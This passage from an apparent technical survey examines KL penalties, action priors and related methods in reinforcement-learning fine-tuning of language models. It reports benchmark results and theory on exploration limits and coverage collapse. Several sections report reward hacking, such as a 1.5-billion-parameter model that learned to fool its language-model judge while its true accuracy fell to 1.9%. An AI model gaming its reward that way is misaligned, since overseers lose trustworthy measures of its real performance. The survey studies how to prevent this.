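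The researchers compared it with a KL penalty and tuned the strength of both for each model size. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics tasks and the win rate against reference answers on general instructions. The "Start" column shows each model's score before reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of reward | Parameters | Start | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
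| Mathematics, language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| General instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
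| General instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| General instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the second row is also strong evidence for the KL penalty. Without any penalty, the larger mathematics model learned to fool its judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the KL penalty, its accuracy reached 55.5%. The penalty also helped in all three tests with a reward model, but with a rule-based checker it made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

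Ackermann and colleagues' success with a judge contrasts with Liu and colleagues' results. The two teams used different tasks, judges and training lengths, and Ackermann and colleagues tuned the penalty weight for each experiment. Neither paper shows which of these differences mattered. The larger mathematics models also appear to have been trained only once each, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

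Gradient regularisation can't detect a hack that lies on a broad, flat peak. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes an extreme case in which a checker accepts every answer, so the gradient is always zero and the method does nothing. In a small simulation from the same paper, hacking became more common even with gradient regularisation. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, though they didn't encounter such peaks in their experiments.

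### Ignoring unreliable reward signals

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, examines each update separately. For every prompt, the algorithm generates several answers and compares their rewards with the group's average. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. An error in the reward model does the most obvious damage when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average.

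SignCert-PO therefore calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move an answer to the other side of the average:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

A is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward. The vector h is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, and h̄ is the group's average representation. The method multiplies each answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is.

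Suppose ε is 0.1 and an answer's representation is at distance 2 from the average. If the answer's reward is 0.6 above the average, Δ is 0.3 and the update is multiplied by two-thirds. If its reward is only 0.1 above the average, Δ is 0.05 and the update is multiplied by −1, so training makes the answer less likely instead of more likely.

On the summarisation task, a model with one billion parameters started with a win rate of 15.7% against human summaries. Standard training raised this to 21.0%, and SignCert-PO raised it to 60.0% with the same KL penalty, β = 0.01. But with a different model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, SignCert-PO reached 66.0%, below both standard training (66.9%) and another method (78.3%). As in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests, the researchers chose every method's settings by the reward that stood in for the true one.

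SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's coefficient β to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed both with their method and without it. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than standard training with the same penalty. Even at its best point, standard training had a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO had at the end. The two methods seem to work best together, with the penalty limiting how far the policy moves and SignCert-PO reducing the influence of the least reliable rewards.

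### Which developers still use the penalty

Laboratories differ on whether to use the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 reports on GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, and Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describe training without the penalty on tasks with rule-based rewards. The team behind Kimi, another Chinese model, kept it to make training more stable. Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, left it out by default because it hadn't improved performance.

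Dropping the penalty makes the most sense when a checker is reliable and good answers may be far from what the base model usually writes. The case for keeping it is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model or judge, as the fall to 1.9% accuracy shows. Even then, developers need to tune the penalty's weight and check some answers independently, because the reward can rise whether the policy is improving or exploiting the judge.

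## Does the prior limit what the agent can learn?

Developers who train a language model against a reliable checker usually want it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The base model supplies the first training samples and often serves as the action prior. The base model can limit learning by giving a good answer zero probability, or a probability too low for the answer to turn up in training. The KL penalty for a good answer can also exceed its reward.

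### Impossible, rare and expensive answers

An answer with zero probability under the prior has an infinite KL penalty, which no finite reward can offset. Language models almost never assign exact zeros, because the formula that turns their scores into probabilities gives every token a positive value. But developers can create zeros through sampling settings. One common setting keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability and sets the rest to zero.

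Rare answers are a more common problem. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* that an answer with probability p takes 1/p samples on average to appear. Algorithms such as GRPO learn from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same question, so if every answer in a group of 16 fails, the model learns nothing from that question. An answer with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in 62,500 such groups. Removing the KL penalty wouldn't help, because the samples would still come from the same model. The answer can become more likely only if training on other questions teaches the model something that carries over to this one.

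The penalty adds a limit of its own. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly with probability c, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy's success rate, μ, then satisfies

μ/(1 − μ) = [c/(1 − c)] × exp(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of about 22,000. The optimal policy is then right more than 99.9% of the time if the base model is right 10% of the time, but only 2.2% of the time if the base model is right once in a million attempts. Lowering β to 0.05 would raise the 2.2% to 99.8%. A fixed penalty therefore restricts learning most on the hardest questions. Dymetman suggests choosing a target success rate and working out β from it. A target of 90% requires β = 0.45 if the base model is right half the time, and 0.23 if it is right 10% of the time.

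Lowering the penalty β allows larger improvements, but it doesn't make rare answers easier to find, and finding those improvements can take far more samples. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, cite a 2025 theorem by Foster and colleagues about the number of samples that training needs to get close to the optimal policy. In the worst case, this number grows at least in proportion to the smaller of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward, and the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises any answer's probability.

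### What repeated attempts can reveal

To test whether training teaches a model to solve new problems, researchers often let the base model try each question many times. They measure pass@k, the share of questions on which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its chance of getting it right at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

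Suppose a base model answers each of two questions correctly 10% of the time. Training raises this to 100% on one question and lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, but the trained model can no longer solve the second question, however many attempts it gets. The base model has a 99.5% chance of solving each question within 50 attempts.

Large values of k can also give a model credit for lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test for language models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would solve about 64% of the questions within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Researchers need to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, or use tasks where guessing is very unlikely to succeed, such as writing programs that must pass many tests.

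A model that fails a question 8,192 times in a row might still be able to answer it. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the 95% upper limit on its success rate is then about 1 in 2,700. Even at that rate, the question would be useless for most training runs.

### The evidence for a ceiling

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version with 128 attempts per question.

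The researchers checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and it gave at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 such questions, and it gave at least one sound solution for 23. On the AIME, the reasoning was sound for five of the six questions that the researchers could judge clearly. The samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern.

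Wu and colleagues tracked which questions each model gained and lost. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which NVIDIA trained for an unusually long time on a wide range of tasks, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved. All eight trained models they tested lost more questions than they gained overall. For some, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A 14-billion-parameter version of Phi-4, for example, gained 16 questions and lost 23.

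Results on individual puzzles differed widely. The table shows how often an earlier version of ProRL and its base model succeeded.

| Puzzle | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Attempts allowed | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Moving boxes between robots | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
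| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On hard graph colouring, the base model could already find solutions, and training made it find them far more reliably. That is a large practical gain, since few users would want to sort through 2,000 attempts. On the box puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested, so training may have extended what the model could do. On leg counting, ProRL reached 30% with two attempts and did not improve with more, while the base model kept finding new solutions.

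The penalty can't be the only cause of the losses. ProRL used a KL penalty, but Wu and colleagues found the same pattern with DAPO, an algorithm without one. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, the share of olympiad problems it solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

The usual objective doesn't explain the losses either. Wu and colleagues prove that its exact optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1, so pass@k can't fall for any k. The losses must come from the way training approximates that optimum.

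Training a model on solutions it did not produce can avoid these limits. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a base model on the same dataset, one with DAPO and the other to imitate worked solutions. With 256 attempts, the imitating model matched or beat the base model on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO model fell behind it on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model was ahead with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but behind with 256, 55.2% to 66.9%. Yue and colleagues found that a model could learn new kinds of reasoning by imitating a stronger one. Both results fit the idea that a model is limited by what it can sample, because imitation supplies answers the model would rarely produce on its own.

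### Success where the base model scores zero

The best evidence against a strict limit comes from tasks that the base model almost never solves. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find paths through pictures of mazes, using 4,700 mazes with paths of up to five steps. Before training, the model solved no maze that required five or more steps, even with 512 attempts at each, and raising the limit to 1,024 attempts gave consistent results. After training, it solved some mazes that required six or seven steps, but still failed at eight or more.

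The reward made this possible by giving partial credit for each correct step before the model's first mistake. A complete path earned twice as much per step. A model that picks each of five steps correctly with probability one quarter gets the whole path right only once in 1,024 attempts on average, but it gets the first step right once in four. Training can make the first step reliable, then the second, and so on. The researchers also chose mostly very easy and fairly hard mazes, so the model kept practising basic moves while attempting longer paths.

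The base model's score of zero is surprisingly low, though. A program that picked five random directions would solve about 39% of five-step mazes within 512 attempts. The base model did worse than chance, so it was probably making a systematic mistake, perhaps misreading the images or giving paths of the wrong length. Training corrected that mistake, but this may be easier than finding a solution among a vast number of possibilities.

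How a model receives the task can also limit learning. In many puzzles, language models get the starting position and a growing list of moves, and have to work out the current position. Yuan and Xie instead gave a 4-billion-parameter model the current position after every move. With the same learning algorithm, this raised success after training from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki, a number puzzle. A trained model can therefore perform badly for reasons that have little to do with its prior, although these figures compare two trained models and don't show how far either went beyond its base model.

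The evidence that the prior limits what an agent can learn comes from small models with publicly documented training methods. In 2026, frontier models solved mathematical problems that had long been open. The laboratories haven't published whether these models trained with an action prior, or how often their base models could have found the same solutions. Better base models, reinforcement learning and longer searches could all have contributed. These successes don't settle whether reinforcement learning can go beyond its prior, but they are a good reason not to assume that the limits found in small models apply to all language models.

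### Training without a penalty

Several teams that train reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that PPO with simple rule-based rewards and no penalty was enough to keep increasing both benchmark scores and the length of the model's reasoning. Its 32-billion-parameter model outperformed a comparable DeepSeek model on three benchmarks with a tenth of the training steps. *DAPO* (2025) also omits the penalty, and *UloRL* (2025) follows it when training models to write very long answers.

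The usual argument against the penalty is that it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. This argument is most convincing when the base model has never learned to reason step by step, because such a model is a poor guide to how the reasoning should look.

DAPO still limits how much each update can change the policy. It stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set percentage since the model generated the current samples. With a 20% limit, a token that started at 1% gets no further reinforcement above 1.2%. DAPO sets a higher limit on increases than on decreases, so rare tokens can become common more quickly. A token that already has a 90% probability can't rise by 20%, so the higher limit mainly helps unlikely tokens.

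Even so, DAPO can't learn from answers it never samples. It trains only on questions with both right and wrong sampled answers, so it skips a question when every sampled answer is wrong.

### How training loses good answers

A small penalty can leave a model with less variety than a large penalty would. If the model can't represent the ideal mixture, which keeps all the correct answers in the prior's proportions, it has to give up some variety or some accuracy.

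Suppose a model can always give one correct answer, which had a probability of 5% under the prior, at a divergence of 3 nats. It can instead give many different answers, of which 40% are correct, at a divergence of 0.1 nats. With β = 1, the single answer scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the varied answers score 0.3. With β = 0.1, the single answer scores higher, at 0.7 compared with 0.39.

Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny language model that writes three-digit sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. A sequence is correct if its first and last digits match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The model picks the last digit using only the middle one, so it can't check whether the last digit matches the first. At β = 0.5, its answers were still varied. At β = 0.2, it wrote 000, 111 or 222 97% of the time, because repeating the previous digit always works. At β = 0.1, it wrote 000 97% of the time.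 The other six correct sequences, which should have made up about half of its answers, had almost disappeared.

The same model could have stayed much closer to the ideal mixture, but with much lower accuracy. The version that covered the correct sequences best, as measured by KL divergence from the ideal mixture, was right 39% of the time, barely more than the prior's 35%. When Dymetman used a larger model that could represent the ideal mixture, training still collapsed at small values of β.

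Randomness in individual tokens doesn't necessarily keep a model's answers varied. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats during training, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. An entropy bonus on tokens could therefore keep the wording varied without encouraging the model to look for new solutions.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, identify another way for training to lose good answers. They study REINFORCE, a basic algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build. In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable score for each answer, and each update raises that score in proportion to

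π(a) × [r(a) − average reward]

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, and a nearly perfect one has a reward of 0.95 and a probability of 60%. Twenty other answers share the remaining 20% and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.77, so the best answer's score rises by 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.046 units and the nearly perfect answer's by 0.6 × 0.18 = 0.108. Since probabilities have to add up to 1, the nearly perfect answer's larger rise makes all the others less likely, including the best one, even though the average reward goes up.

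In this example, the best answer loses only a little probability at first, but Huang and colleagues prove that the loss can be much larger. They construct a problem in which the base model finds the best answer within about six attempts on average. During training, the answer's probability becomes exponentially small before it recovers, even though the average reward never falls. This "coverage collapse", as they call it, happens even with exact gradients, so more samples per update wouldn't prevent it.

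A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse either. A strong penalty keeps the final policy too close to the base model to perform well. A penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect performance starts to pull the policy back only after it has almost stopped giving the best answer.

### Resetting the prior

Developers can avoid this choice by moving the prior as the model improves. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the long training behind its 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes the procedure:

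1. Train the model with a KL penalty towards π0 until its results on a set of test questions get worse or stop improving.
2. Replace π0 with a recent copy of the model, which brings the divergence back to about zero.
3. Clear the optimiser's memory of earlier updates.
4. Continue training with a penalty towards the new π0.

If each round reached its exact optimum, the policy after t rounds would be

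π_t(a) ∝ π0(a) exp(t r(a)/β)

where π0 is the original prior. This is the policy that a single round with a penalty weight of β/t would aim for. Resets therefore don't change the destination, but they divide the journey into short steps. Each step can use a strong penalty, which keeps good answers from disappearing on the way.

Huang and colleagues prove that this works if each round gets close enough to its optimum. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the base model needs six attempts on average to find a best answer, β is 1 and training has 100 rounds. If each round ends within about 0.00000005 nats of its optimum, the final policy's average reward is within 0.025 of the maximum. For at least 79% of prompts, the best answers also stay at least half as likely throughout training as they were under the base model. Huang and colleagues show that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can get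 this close with a manageable number of samples, but only if training adjusts a single layer on top of fixed features and the reward depends linearly on those features. The number of samples also grows with the number of attempts the base model needs, so a one-in-a-million answer is still hard to find with resets.

NVIDIA's team used a penalty weight of only 0.0001 and still found that the penalty came to dominate training and slowed learning. They kept the penalty because their starting model could already reason coherently and the penalty made training more stable. The first of their eight runs ended with falling test scores. After a reset, the second run used the same settings and the scores rose again. Later runs also changed the data, the reward or the length of the answers, so it is hard to tell how much each reset contributed.

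Overall, the share of correct first attempts rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These gains show that learning can continue long after a fixed prior would have slowed it down. But they are gains on single attempts. Wu and colleagues tested models from the same project with many attempts per question and found that the models lost the ability to solve more questions than they gained.

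Resets have a serious drawback if the prior is meant to keep the agent's behaviour acceptable. At the warehouse junction, with β = 1, the robot took the shortcut 2.8% of the time under the designers' prior. If the designers replaced that prior with the robot's latest policy after each round, the robot would take the shortcut 62% of the time after five rounds. The change in each round would look modest, but together the changes would undo the restriction. Resets are therefore much better suited to rewards from a reliable checker than to rewards from a flawed proxy.

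Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, use a target that changes with every answer. The original model corrects obvious mistakes in the trained model's answer and leaves the rest unchanged. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training also encourages the trained model to write it. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model on dialogue and programming, the reward plateaued early with a fixed KL penalty but kept rising with the corrections. Without any constraint, the model's answers eventually became much worse. On four programming benchmarks, a smaller model trained with the corrections scored on average 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with DAPO alone. Part of the gain may come from the extra training examples rather than from the changing target.

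### Making rare answers easier to find

The remaining option is to change what the model samples during training. Lee and colleagues add a short hint to the question, such as "Pythagorean theorem", which suggests an approach without giving the solution. If a hint raises the probability of a correct answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts rises from 0.08% to 7.7%. The hint brings out behaviour that the model could already produce but rarely did, much like steering a robot's generative policy by controlling its noise.

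A small language model wrote two hints for each problem in advance, and nobody checked whether they were useful. During training, each attempt received no hint half the time and one of the two at random otherwise. The model being trained won't have hints when people use it, so the training also teaches it to produce the successful answers from the original question alone.

Lee and colleagues' method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.2% to 48.9%, using eight attempts per question during training. GRPO needed 32 attempts to reach 48.7%, and its score fell to 45.1% with 64. Lee and colleagues' method used about a fifth as many tokens as GRPO with 32 attempts, including the tokens used to write the hints.

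Random hints worked better than the ones ranked most helpful, which suggests the benefit came from trying different approaches rather than from being told the right one. The method still needs a source of hints, and a fixed set may become less useful as the model learns the approaches in it. Lee and colleagues suggest writing new hints that take account of what the model can already do.
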